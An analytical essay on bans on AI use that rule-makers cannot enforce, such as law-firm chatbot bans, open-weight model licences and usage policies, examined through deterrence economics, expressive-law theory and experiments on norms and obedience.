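# What unenforceable prohibitions on AI use achieve and what they cost

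## What makes a ban on AI use unenforceable

A prohibition on AI use is unenforceable when the rule-maker can rarely detect, prove or punish violations. Examples include employers' bans on chatbots that staff can open on their own phones, AI companies' bans on uses whose purpose they cannot check, and the conditions developers set on the use of models that anyone can download. People disagree about whether these rules do any good. Some argue that many people follow a rule simply because it is the rule. Others argue that people learn from such rules to take rules less seriously, and that the burden falls mainly on those who obey.

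In early 2025, the chief technology officer of Hill Dickinson, a law firm with more than a thousand staff in England and abroad, emailed staff about their use of AI tools. In seven days, the firm had recorded more than 32,000 hits to ChatGPT, more than 3,000 to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and almost 50,000 to the writing assistant Grammarly. Staff were also uploading files to such tools. Much of this broke the firm's AI policy, according to BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use*, and the firm ended general access and required staff to request the tools they wanted. The firm later played the story down and said that nobody had uploaded client files, according to Legal Futures' *Law firm plays down BBC story on restricting AI use*.

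The figure of 32,000 does not measure how many people used ChatGPT, or how often, because a single visit can produce several hits. It also covers only the traffic that the firm could monitor. A solicitor who uses ChatGPT on a private phone with a mobile connection adds nothing to the count and bypasses the firm's block, so only the firm's instruction applies to that use.

"Prohibition" here means that instruction. A technical block differs because it makes an act harder whatever people think of the rule, and firms often use the two together. The American law firm Michael Best & Friedrich was stricter than Hill Dickinson. It blocked ChatGPT at work and banned the internal use of publicly accessible AI tools after consulting clients and hearing from its insurers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law's AI Challenge Drives New Conversation About Training* (2023). Hill Dickinson's staff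 can apply for access, but the firm still forbids any use it has not approved and has to find that use.

### Why a breach goes unpunished

To punish a breach, a rule-maker has to notice it, show who committed it, and lawfully impose a penalty. A ban is unenforceable when the rule-maker usually can't do at least one of these.

Violations of a ban on AI use often go unnoticed, because an employer can see roughly only what happens on its own network and machines. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how a company might find unapproved AI software on its Windows computers ("shadow AI" is the common business term for AI that staff use outside approved systems). An administrator who watches the network sees an encrypted connection to a remote service, often through a delivery network that unrelated services share, and cannot tell from this which program opened the connection.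 Network monitoring also misses laptops outside the corporate network and models that run entirely on the user's own machine, which send no traffic out. Nor can a company block every AI service, because there are too many. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in September 2026 that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" (quoted in Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*).

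In other cases the rule-maker has the suspicious work but cannot prove that AI was used. A manager may read a memo that sounds like a chatbot, but the memo contains no record of how its author wrote it. An AI-text detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a language model produced a passage, based on statistical patterns such as how predictable the word choice is. Its score is weak evidence of what a particular person did because it measures only the wording, and detectors also flag some text that people wrote unaided.

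Detection on the computer itself has a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out with tools, for instance by running commands. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program communicating with a service unrelated to AI. In their tests, two simple detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every such twin. An employer who relied on those rules would accuse people whose software merely resembled an agent.

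A breach is even harder to prove when a rule forbids a purpose. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into handing over a password or money but can look identical to a harmless email. The company running the model can read the whole email, but the breach lies in what the user intends to do with it.

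In the remaining case, everyone can see the breach but no valid sanction exists. Roman law called one form of this a *lex imperfecta*, which McGinn (2015) describes as a statute that prohibits or discourages conduct without setting a penalty or cancelling the legal effects of the act. Until 2013, Colorado similarly prohibited adultery without specifying a criminal penalty. In AI, the gap usually arises because a private rule binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a company forbids its users to train rival models on its chatbot's answers. A user posts some answers online, and a competitor collects them and trains on them. The competitor never accepted the terms, so it has not breached a contract, however openly it acts. Henderson and Lemley doubt that many such terms would hold up in court even against the user who did accept them.

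### Rules that nobody can enforce and rules that nobody does enforce

Police officers tend to overlook drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, although they could stop any of them. This differs from having no way to see that a rule has been broken, but both situations result in many breaches and few penalties.

It can be hard to tell whether a ban on AI use cannot be enforced or simply has not been. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that no developer had gone to court for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms. The only enforcement they reported was that some platforms had suspended accounts. They thought sexual images of real people made without their consent should have provided perfect test cases. The licences of freely available image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost universally contain terms that would prohibit such images, yet people made them and no developer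 sued. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost is a sufficient explanation, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world and some lawyers would probably take the cases for free. They suspect that the developers' legal position is too uncertain. However, in August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney brought a case under public law against the owners of websites that misused open models, so a determined party could find and pursue at least some of these breaches.

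Whether a rule-maker chooses not to enforce a ban or cannot detect breaches matters a good deal to someone thinking about breaking it. A rule-maker who is holding back can start enforcing the ban tomorrow and choose whom to start with, while one who cannot detect breaches first needs better technology or an informer.

Most rules can be enforced with enough money or intrusion. An employer could collect phones at the door or record every screen. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Becker (1974) centres his analysis on the cost of finding and convicting offenders. He cites an estimate that American police and courts in 1965 spent about 500 dollars on each reported major felony and about 2,000 dollars on each person arrested for one. He then asks how many offences a society should let pass, given what it costs to catch the rest. When people call a ban unenforceable,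 they usually mean that enforcing it would take more money or intrusion than the rule-maker will accept.

Enforceability is therefore a matter of degree, and it varies even within a single rule. The useful measure is detection probability, the chance that a given breach is discovered and traced to the person who committed it. Suppose an office bans unapproved AI. On a desktop that the employer manages, a visit to a chatbot's website is fairly easy to log. An agent that runs only now and then on the same desktop is harder to catch. The detector that Canale and Soulis built runs once an hour, and in their tests about one scan in three picked up an agent of this sort. If the scans were independent, which they probably are not, an agent that ran on and off all day would escape eight scans in a row about 4 percent of the time. A script that ran for two minutes and stopped would escape far more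 often. On the employee's own phone, the detection probability is close to zero unless a colleague sees the screen.

### The deterrence condition

Deterrence is obedience that comes from the expected penalty. Becker's starting point is that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit of it exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to a simple condition. Let $b$ be the benefit of breaking the rule compared with obeying it, $p$ the detection probability and $F$ the size of the penalty. The person breaks the rule when

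$$b > p \times F.$$

In a hypothetical case, a lawyer saves time worth 150 dollars a week by using a forbidden chatbot on a private phone. The firm has a 1 percent chance of finding out each week, and the penalty, say a lost bonus, is 5,000 dollars. The expected penalty is therefore only 50 dollars a week, so the lawyer uses the chatbot and comes out 100 dollars a week ahead on average.

To change that decision, the firm would have to raise the detection probability above 3 percent or the penalty above 15,000 dollars, the points at which the lawyer breaks even. Neither is absurd. But if the true detection probability on a private phone is 0.1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 150,000 dollars, and an employer has few lawful means of taking that much from anyone. The harshest penalty it can normally impose is dismissal.

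If the chance of detection is 1 percent each week, the firm has about a 40 percent chance of catching the lawyer at least once in 50 weeks. The benefits of breaking the rule over that period, 7,500 dollars, still exceed the expected penalties of 2,500 dollars, but someone who dislikes risk might well stop rather than face a 40 percent chance of an unpleasant meeting. Most people would not call a rule with those odds unenforceable. A ban can therefore do something to deter a daily habit even if it does almost nothing to deter a single use.

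Enforcement can fail through either term of the condition. When the rule-maker cannot see a breach, or cannot trace it to a person, $p$ is low. When no valid sanction exists, $F$ is zero, and better detection makes no difference. In the formula, doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling $F$, but Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the chance of conviction matters more than a change in the punishment. If they are right, an AI ban with a heavy penalty and a tiny chance of detection deters even less than the product $pF$ suggests.

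### Who makes the rule, and what that party can do

Restrictions on open-weight models raise the same problem as workplace bans. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model lets people download its weights and run the model on their own computers without the developer's involvement. Developers usually attach a licence that forbids certain uses. They may also build in technical safeguards, but Henderson and Lemley found no reliable way to prevent harmful modification once the weights have been released.

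A provision in California's AI Transparency Act illustrates the difficulty. As Henderson and Lemley describe the Act, a provider must build hidden, traceable labels into the content its system generates and require licensees by contract to keep the labelling capability intact. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed it, the provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The provider can enforce the revocation against a customer who reaches the model through its servers by cutting the connection, but someone who already has a copy of the weights can still run the model without permission.

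A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, lists the purposes for which an AI provider forbids its models to be used. It can accompany an open-weight model, but the more familiar kind governs a hosted service such as ChatGPT, where every request passes through the company's computers. The company therefore sees far more of how its models are used than an employer or a publisher of weights does. OpenAI, for example, has identified foreign adversaries who used its systems for disinformation campaigns. Clauses that depend on the user's purpose are difficult to enforce, as with the phishing email.

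| | Who makes the rule | What that party can see | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace ban | The employer | Traffic on its own network and activity on machines it manages, but not private phones | Block websites, warn, discipline or dismiss |
| Open-weight restriction | The developer, through a licence, or a government | At most, who downloads from an official page; nothing that happens on the user's computer | Revoke the licence, or take a user it can identify to court; it cannot recall copies |
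| Usage-policy clause on a hosted service | The company that runs the model | What users type and what the model returns, but not what users do with it afterwards | Refuse the request, suspend the account, in principle sue |

Of the three, the employer can impose the strongest sanctions but sees little of what people do off its premises. The company behind a hosted model can see the text closely, but its usual penalty is mild because a suspended user may open another account. A developer of open weights is poorly placed both to detect violations and to punish them.

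In the corners of this table where a breach is easy to hide, the deterrence condition predicts that everyone who gains from breaking the rule will break it, so the ban will have no effect. That prediction may be wrong, because some people have an internalised duty, a reluctance to break a rule even when nobody could find out, and because a rule may also change conduct by what it says, which lawyers call its expressive effect. The ban may also change something other than the amount of AI use. BBC News reported that a spokesperson for Britain's data protection regulator, responding to the Hill Dickinson story, warned that outlawing AI would "drive staff to use it under the radar". If so, the employer can no longer see the AI use but has not reduced it, and colleagues who obey do the same work more slowly. The remaining question is what a prohibition changes once deterrence is close to zero,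 and whom it disadvantages.

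## How a rule can change conduct without punishment

Smoking was common in American airport terminals until the authorities put up signs forbidding it. Compliance then became almost perfect, although officials apparently never enforced the ban. Cooter (2000), in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, uses the case to argue that a law can change behaviour without deterring anyone. The expected penalty was close to zero before and after the signs went up, so deterrence alone cannot explain the change.

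Cooter also gives the example of Berkeley, California, where the council passed an ordinance requiring owners to clean up after their dogs. The pavements became much cleaner, though not spotless, and officials never issued a citation. Cooter thinks residents became bolder about complaining to inconsiderate owners, and owners anticipated the complaints. So in both places people who broke the rule faced a kind of punishment from bystanders, who could see the cigarette or the dog.

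### How an announcement tips a crowd

Cooter defines a social norm as an obligation that ordinary people back with their own sanctions, such as a rebuke or a refusal to do business. Obeying a norm usually requires some sacrifice. Many people will make a small sacrifice because they think they ought to obey, and a few will make a large one. The rest obey only when it is in their interest.

In Cooter's model, a rule becomes less burdensome to obey as more people obey it. Nobody rebukes a person who lights up when almost everybody in the terminal smokes, but when few people smoke, the non-smokers complain and lighting up becomes unpleasant, so holding back is easier by comparison. In his illustrative figures, if fewer than 20 percent of people obey, some of them find the burden too great and give up, which adds to the burden on the rest, and obedience falls to zero. If more than 20 percent obey,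 obedience moves to 50 percent and stays there. The outcome depends on what people expect of each other.

An announcement can change those expectations. If people read the sign and conclude that at least a fifth of the others will comply, they comply themselves, others follow, and the expectation proves correct. This requires no change in anyone's values or in the official penalty. In the same figures, a real penalty would lower the tipping point to about 15 percent and raise the stable level of obedience to about 65 percent.

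People also have to believe the announcement. Cooter uses the game-theory concept of cheap talk, meaning statements that don't change anyone's payoffs. Cheap talk is credible when the speaker wants the listener to know the speaker's true plans, as when two people are trying to meet in New York. Politicians who announce unrealistic plans lose credibility because citizens conclude that they are planning something else. Cooter therefore advises officials to wait until conditions are right before announcing a smoking ban. He notes that people in France often flout such bans, presumably because fewer of them have internalised the norm. An employer who bans chatbots but sets deadlines that only chatbot users can meet loses credibility in the same way as those politicians.

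### Disapproval and duty as costs

The deterrence condition compares the benefit of a breach, $b$, only with the expected penalty, $p \times F$. Cooter's account adds two further costs. Let $S$ be what other people's disapproval costs the person, $q$ the chance that people whose opinion matters to that person learn of the breach, and $d$ the strength of the person's internalised duty, measured as the benefit the person would give up rather than break the rule. The person now breaks the rule when

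$$b > p \times F + q \times S + d.$$

People can disapprove of a violation only if they learn of it, so $S$ counts in proportion to $q$, whereas the effect of duty does not depend on $q$. In Cooter's earlier *Expressive Law and Economics*, internalising a norm means attaching a psychological penalty to the forbidden act, and a person feels that penalty whether or not anyone is watching.

The hypothetical lawyer saves 150 dollars' worth of time a week with a forbidden chatbot and faces an expected penalty of 50 dollars, so disapproval would have to make up the other 100 dollars. If there is a 2 percent chance each week that a colleague sees the phone, that disapproval would have to hurt as much as losing 5,000 dollars. Strangers are almost certain to notice a smoker in an airport, so a telling-off has to hurt only slightly more than going without the cigarette to deter the smoker.

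If the disapproval costs the lawyer a more ordinary 1,000 dollars, its expected cost is 20 dollars a week, and an internalised duty worth more than 80 dollars is enough to make the lawyer obey. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ are not entirely independent, since the colleague who sees the phone may also report it.

People differ a great deal in $d$. Until 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York were immune from penalties for parking tickets. *Expressive law and social norms* (Nadler, 2024) reports a study which found that the diplomats most likely to leave tickets unpaid came from countries with high levels of government corruption. All the diplomats were equally immune, so the difference probably reflects attitudes to rules that they brought from home.

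One source of duty is legitimacy, the belief that a rule-maker has the right to be obeyed. Nadler says there is a great deal of evidence that the legitimacy of legal authorities depends on whether their procedures are fair. She also says that people under light pressure may see their compliance as a choice and bring their attitudes into line with it, much as shoppers come to like a product more after choosing it over a close rival. If the pressure is too heavy, they attribute their compliance to it and their attitudes do not change. A weakly enforced rule might therefore persuade some of the people who obey it, whereas a technical block would only prevent the conduct.

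### Coordination and information

Fear of penalties does not explain all compliance, and Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, questions whether it is even the typical motive. In one of the two books he reviews, *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams identifies two ways that what a law expresses can affect conduct, by coordinating people and by informing them.

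Nadler illustrates coordination with a crossroads where a yield sign faces the east–west traffic. North–south drivers know from the sign that they can carry on. East–west drivers know this, so they give way even if no police officer is near. The sign works because drivers on both roads want to avoid a crash and need to know what the others will do. It creates what game theorists call a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because they expect each other to.

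The information channel covers what people learn from the fact that a law exists. They may learn about the act itself. For example, people may infer from a smoking ban that smoke is more dangerous than they had thought. They may also learn what others approve of. McAdams thinks laws can be better evidence of public attitudes than opinion polls, because polls are infrequent and soon out of date.

Roy (2025), in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, doubts that people often learn about each other this way. A law can inform them only if they know it better than they know how the people around them behave, and surveys suggest that the reverse is usually true. In Germany in 2008, fewer than half the population knew of a comprehensive workplace harassment policy introduced two years earlier. Employees in Britain who said they knew the law on sexual harassment filled in its details from what they believed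 and what they saw at work. Roy adds that people care about particular groups, such as their colleagues or family, whose views a national law may not represent. Shaming someone for breaking the law works only where people think the law deserves obedience.

Roy's argument applies to the workplace. An employee who has never read the firm's AI policy but sees a manager with a chatbot open during a meeting will probably assume chatbots are allowed.

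### Statements that change nobody's conduct

A rule-maker might want to make a statement even if nobody acts on it. Nadler gives the example of sodomy laws. Supporters and opponents both understood that the laws were unlikely to change sexual behaviour, and were arguing about what kind of community they lived in.

Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, distinguishes law's function of "making statements" from its direct control of behaviour. He thinks the statements make most sense as attempts to change social norms, but that lawmakers should not enact a statement that has bad consequences, even if it seems reasonable or noble. For example, some people object that emissions trading treats clean air as an ordinary good with a price, but Sunstein does not think this is a good objection if trading saves billions of dollars and protects the environment equally well.

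A law firm might likewise ban chatbots to show clients that it takes confidentiality seriously. If the ban leads staff to paste client files into private accounts that the firm cannot secure, Sunstein's condition counts against the ban, even if clients welcome the message.

In *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000), Adler goes further and denies that a law's meaning has any basic moral weight. He accepts that official statements can have effects, and he points out that a utilitarian will agree that an official ought to say something if saying it leads to the best results. But the statement then matters only as a means to those results.

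Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, reply that Adler has confused expression with communication. To express an attitude is to show it in speech or action, even without intending anyone to notice. A shoplifter's furtive glances express an intention to steal, though the shoplifter does not want to communicate it. They judge actions partly by the reasons behind them. A man who stays away from his mother in hospital to avoid infecting her does nothing wrong, but if he stays away to spare himself unpleasantness, the same act expresses a callous attitude and is arguably wrong. They apply this to states as well. A law denying black people the vote expresses contempt, even if the legislators feel none themselves and are only pandering to white voters.

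In his rejoinder, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler concedes that he and his opponents had been arguing about different things. He had criticised theories about the linguistic meaning of law, while they were defending a theory about attitudes. He lists theories about law's cultural impact as a separate kind.

Whether signs cleared the smoke from airports is therefore a separate question, on which both sides could agree. Their dispute matters when a ban on AI use changes nobody's conduct. Under Adler's argument, the message of such a ban does not in itself count in its favour. Anderson and Pildes leave room for a defence, but by their reasoning, banning chatbots out of care for clients differs from issuing the same ban in order to blame staff later.

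### Evidence from ballots, games and legal limits

Cooter's evidence about smoke in airports and dirt on pavements is anecdotal. Funk (2007), in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, set out to test the idea with proper data. In her 2004 working paper of the same title, she explains that nobody had measured the smoke or the dirt over time, so either may already have been declining. There was also no comparison group. Pavements in San Francisco, which had no such law in her example, may have become cleaner in the same years.

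In 1951, five Swiss cantons (states) required citizens to vote and fined those who did not, usually one franc, which was less than a dollar. Four of the five later abolished the duty at different times. Funk compared turnout across all the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, allowing for lasting differences between cantons and for changes that affected the whole country. Abolishing the duty lowered turnout by between 6 and 10 percentage points, depending on whether she weighted the cantons by population.

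The loss of a one-franc fine can hardly explain this. Funk also looked at postal voting, which saved citizens a trip to the polls, a saving worth far more than a franc. Its introduction had no significant effect on turnout.

However, her result rests on only four changes in the law and depends heavily on one canton. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 percentage points in Aargau, where about 80 percent of citizens had been voting. It fell by roughly 5 to 10 points in St. Gallen and Thurgau, and she found no drop in Zurich. When she left Aargau out, the unweighted estimate fell from 10 points to 7, and the weighted estimate fell from 6 to 3, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Turnout in St. Gallen had already dropped sharply before the change. When she allowed each canton its own trend, only Aargau still showed a clear effect.

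Zurich was also the only canton to raise its fine substantially, from one franc to ten, and turnout there was lower under the higher fine. Funk cautiously suggests that citizens may have started to treat the fine as a price for staying home and stopped feeling guilty about not voting. If so, the terms of the extended condition are not independent, because raising $F$ can lower $d$.

Swiss authorities enforced the duty to vote weakly, but they knew exactly who had failed to vote. Most sent a yearly bill or added the fine to the person's taxes, and in some small districts an officer called at the house. Funk notes that the bills reminded citizens of their duty and that the collectors knew who the "sinners" were. Non-voters therefore faced a tiny fine but were almost certain to be detected, whereas people who break a ban on private chatbot use may face a severe penalty with almost no chance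 of detection. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote with no sanction, which would be a closer match for an unenforceable ban. Funk did not estimate the effect of that duty, partly because citizens there might have forgotten it existed.

Laboratory experiments make it easier to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of its penalty. In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007), 108 students at the University of Siena played an anonymous game in groups of six. Each student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.3 tokens to each member of the group, so the group received 1.8 tokens while the contributor lost a net 0.7.

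The experimenters set the minimum contribution at 0, 4 or 16 tokens and varied nothing else. Students could still give any amount. There was a 1 in 12 chance of an audit, which cost a student 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum and paid 1.2 tokens for each token above it. On average, the audit therefore made each contributed token worth only 0.1 tokens more, whatever the minimum, so a student who cared only about money would still have given nothing.

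| Required minimum | Average contribution | What students expected others to give | Average contribution across fixed levels of others' giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 tokens | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 tokens | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

The high minimum raised contributions by almost 7 tokens. The low one made no significant difference, perhaps because it was less than students were giving anyway.

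Expectations explain part of the effect. Many people are conditional co-operators, who contribute if they think others will, and the high minimum led students to expect larger contributions from each other. To look for a further effect, Galbiati and Vertova asked each student how much they would give at every possible average contribution by the rest of the group, from 0 to 20. Students under a higher minimum gave more on average across these same cases. So the obligation appears to have changed how much they wanted to contribute, as well as how much they expected others to contribute.

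This experiment also involved enforcement. Students faced a 1 in 12 chance of an audit, which is higher than the chance of catching someone on a private phone, and a student who gave nothing under the 16-token rule stood to lose 19.2 tokens if audited. But students didn't know who else was in their group, so personal disapproval can explain little of the result. This makes the experiment the best evidence here that a rule can work through $d$ alone.

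A rule's effect on conduct may not last. Galbiati and Vertova (2008) report in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* that when players repeated a public good game, an obligation to contribute a minimum amount raised average contributions and changed how fast they declined, but could not sustain cooperation over time. An unexpected increase in the minimum raised contributions only temporarily. A ban on AI use resembles the repeated game more than a single round, since staff face the same temptation every working day.

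*Expressive Law: Framing or Equilibrium Selection?* reports an experiment that suggests a narrower effect. The experiment simulated a law by attaching a probabilistic penalty to one of the choices in each of three games. In a coordination game, where players do best by matching each other, announcing the penalty made them switch to the outcome that was better for everyone. The announcement had no effect in a "crowding" game or in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. The prisoner's dilemma result is hard to reconcile with the Siena result, because the public-good game also rewards selfish play whatever others do. However, the Siena students were told explicitly what the rule required of each person, and only the demanding version changed their contributions.

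People's opinion of an act can change before their conduct does. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) measured social norms directly in experiments with 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Participants judged short descriptions of acts to which a legal threshold applies, and their answers affected how much they were paid. Acts just on either side of a threshold are nearly identical. If a speed limit is 70 miles an hour, for instance, driving at 71 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 69, so a sudden drop in approval at the limit is probably due to the law.

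Lane and colleagues conclude that laws can change social norms. An earlier version of the paper, Lane and Nosenzo's *Law and Norms* (2020), had about 800 participants and found that laws often do, but not always. The experiments concern real laws, with whatever enforcement those laws have, so they do not show that an unenforced law has the same influence. They also measure what people judge acceptable, not what they do when alone. The results fit a model in which people care about their social image, but someone using a chatbot unseen has little social image at stake.

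### What reaches AI use that nobody sees

None of this evidence concerns AI, and in most of the cases other people could see the breach. Disapproval is the effect that applies least well to AI use. On a private phone, $q$ is close to zero, so even strong disapproval does little to deter use. If most of the team use chatbots, a colleague who notices also probably won't mind, and may instead complain that someone who refuses to use one is slow.

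Roy describes a more hopeful case, South Korea's 2015 anti-graft law, which capped acceptable gifts at 50,000 won (about 45 dollars). Spending on gifts soon fell, even though people exchange gifts in private and the police can rarely check. But every gift has a recipient, who sees it and may be embarrassed by it, whereas a lawyer can ask a chatbot to summarise a contract without anyone else's cooperation.

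For the same reason, private AI use is rarely a coordination problem. The driver at the crossroads wants to give way if the other car is going to carry on, but the lawyer saves time with the chatbot whether or not colleagues use one. The lawyer's situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, where the simulated law had no effect.

Students might be an exception. They might be content to write their own essays as long as they believe that their classmates are doing the same, and a ban could support that belief. Roy objected that people learn more from the conduct around them than from the law, but students cannot easily observe private AI use, so the rule may be the best evidence they have of what their classmates do. However, a single rumour that half the class is cheating could undo their belief, and the teacher would have no way to disprove it.

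Information about risk can change conduct even when nobody is watching. If a ban leads a solicitor to realise that an outside company may keep whatever staff paste into its chatbot, the solicitor may see less benefit in using it. In the extended condition, this lowers $b$. It works only if the solicitor did not already know about the risk and believes the employer. A ban without reasons conveys little about risk, and someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without visible harm will probably trust that experience over the policy.

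That leaves internalised duty, which is the most promising way to influence conduct that no one sees but is hard for a rule-maker to control. Cooter thinks the state has limited power to instil values, because officials are too remote from citizens to judge and reward character. Family, friends and colleagues instil them better, and the law works best when it aligns with what they already teach. An employer is closer to its staff than a state is to its citizens, but an AI company that publishes a usage policy for millions of strangers is at least as remote as a state.

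Whether people follow a rule without the threat of punishment also depends on what it prohibits. Solicitors already accept a duty of confidentiality, which can support a rule against giving client files to outside companies. A rule against using a chatbot to reword an email has much less support of this kind, and staff may see it as merely a management preference.

People also stop obeying out of duty when they would have to give up too much. In Cooter's model, many people will give up a little to follow a norm, but few will give up a lot. Suppose half of a firm's lawyers would forgo 20 dollars' worth of saved time a week to respect a chatbot ban, and a tenth would forgo 200 dollars' worth. If only duty holds them back, half obey while the chatbot would save them 20 dollars' worth of time a week. Once better models raise that to 200 dollars, only a tenth obey, even though the rule and the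 lawyers' sense of duty haven't changed.

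## How unenforced rules lose authority

If nine in ten lawyers at a firm ignore its chatbot ban, the tenth will probably find out. Opponents of unenforceable rules worry that when people see others break the ban without consequence, they will lower their estimate of how many colleagues obey it, and some who had obeyed it will stop. They also worry that these people will then take the firm less seriously on other matters, such as expenses or client confidentiality. The firm would be roughly where it was before the ban if staff only stopped obeying it, but worse off if they also became careless about confidentiality.

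Researchers in the Netherlands found some evidence for this sequence, according to ArtsJournal's *When ‘Do Not Litter’ Signs Make People Litter More* (2011). People who noticed that others had disregarded a clearly stated rule were more likely to break it themselves and to ignore a different rule. Litter beside a sign that forbids littering is evidence that people ignore signs, so a rule that people visibly ignore may do more harm than no rule. But a lawyer who uses a chatbot on a private phone leaves nothing for colleagues to see, so they would have to learn of the breach some other way.

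### One breach among ten teams

A visible breach does not always spread. Suppose a firm with ten teams bans chatbots. Team 1 always ignores the ban, and each of the others obeys only if it believes that enough other teams do. Team 2 needs all nine other teams to obey, Team 3 needs at least eight, Team 4 at least seven, and so on down to Team 10, which needs at least one.

Team 1 starts using a chatbot openly. Team 2 now sees eight other teams obeying the ban instead of nine, so it stops obeying too. That leaves seven for Team 3, which needed eight, so it also stops. Each breach lowers the number of obeying teams below what the next team needs, and in the end all ten use chatbots.

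Now suppose Team 2 needs only eight others to obey, and nothing else changes. When Team 1 breaks the ban, Teams 2 and 3 each still see eight others obeying, so they keep obeying and the breach spreads no further. On average, the nine conditional teams need 5 others to obey in the first version and 4.9 in the second, so a survey of attitudes to the ban would barely distinguish the two firms. Yet obedience falls to zero in the first firm and only to 90 percent in the second. The outcome depends on whether one team is so close to its limit that a single breach leads it to break the ban too, and whether another team is close enough to its own limit to follow after that second breach.

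The teams respond to what they believe, so a rumour can have the same effect as a breach. If Teams 2 and 3 in the second version hear that Team 10 is using chatbots, they count only seven obedient teams and stop obeying. The others follow in turn, and eventually the rumour about Team 10 comes true. But if Team 1 secretly used its chatbot on private phones, the other nine would go on obeying.

An employer can itself reveal how common AI use is among its staff. Hill Dickinson's email about its staff's heavy use of ChatGPT gave anyone who had thought that few colleagues used it reason to reconsider. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, raises the possibility that rigorous copyright enforcement might similarly signal that many people disobey the law, and so lead more people to disobey it.

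### Why nobody reported the duels

Falling obedience also makes a breach safer, because many rules depend on people reporting each other. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, build a model around this. Each person chooses how far to go in some behaviour, such as evading tax, and then meets a random partner. People do better when their partner behaves as they do. The law sets an upper limit. The authorities discover a breach by themselves with probability $\eta$, and otherwise learn of it only if the partner reports it. A law-abiding partner gains by reporting, because the authorities then force the offender down to the limit. A partner who is also over the limit cannot report without attracting attention, and stays silent. If a share $s$ of the population is law-abiding, an offender's detection probability is therefore

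$$p = \eta + (1-\eta)\,s.$$

So $p$ falls as people stop obeying, which tempts more people to stop. Law-breaking can therefore keep growing, and obedience to the same law with the same fine may settle at a high or low level.

The lawyer in the earlier example saves 150 dollars' worth of time a week and risks a 5,000-dollar penalty, with a 1 percent chance each week that the firm notices and a 2 percent chance that a colleague sees the phone. If colleagues who obey the ban report what they see and the others don't, the expected penalty is about 149 dollars a week when every colleague obeys, which is almost enough to deter the lawyer. It falls to about 100 dollars when half of them obey and 50 when none do. The first two figures are too high, since many people who obey a rule would still not inform on a colleague. Jackson himself says that whistle-blowing is very hard to destigmatise because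 it often means reporting on one's own community (Parker, 2014, *Laws may be ineffective if they don't reflect social norms, scholar says*).

Duelling is Acemoglu and Jackson's main historical example. Louis XIII outlawed it in France in 1626, and he and Louis XIV had officers executed for taking part. French officers still fought a reported 10,000 duels, with more than 4,000 deaths, in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities did not see most duels and relied on participants, witnesses and bystanders to report them, but soldiers and the upper classes regarded duelling as normal. Even the threat of execution had little effect because too few people reported duels. Duellists also deal mostly with each other, so fewer law-abiding people are in a position to report them. A ban on AI use would face the same problem in a team whose members swap chatbot prompts.

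In the model, a stricter law restrains the people who still obey it but pushes others into breaking it. Suddenly imposing a law that conflicts sharply with existing norms causes widespread law-breaking, while tightening it gradually can change the norms along the way. Heavier fines reduce the number of offenders, but those who remain commit more serious violations because the other offenders they hope to meet are now more extreme.

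In the model, people who break one law are also reluctant to call the authorities about another, even if they have lost no respect for anyone. Jackson's example, in Parker's article, is that tough immigration laws can turn companies into outlaws, which then affects how they treat other rules, such as those on worker safety. Suppose an associate who uses a banned chatbot to tidy up emails sees a colleague paste a client's contract into a public chatbot. Reporting the colleague invites questions about the associate's own chatbot use, so the ban on harmless uses makes the harmful use harder to discover.

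Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate their theory with examples that do not test it. They cite estimates that tax evasion left 30 percent of taxes unpaid in Greece in 2011, compared with 7 percent in the United Kingdom, but the two countries differ in many ways besides their norms.

### Legitimacy and obedience

People who accept a rule-maker's authority may obey even when no colleague would report them. Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, concluded that people comply more because they think legal authorities are legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment. In his study, the two main factors behind compliance with everyday laws were whether people thought the particular act was wrong and whether they thought the law in general deserved respect and obedience. In a later review, Tyler (2015) reported that legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation with the authorities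 at least as strongly as fear of punishment does. Fear may explain very little, since *Obeying the Law in America* cites a review by Robert MacCoun in which people's estimates of the risk of being caught and punished accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

If legitimacy matters this much, it supports all of an employer's rules, and a failed ban that damaged it would weaken the others too. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, describe legitimacy as something a legal system can "cash out" to win the public over to an unusual view. A system with too little legitimacy may be unable to change anyone's mind.

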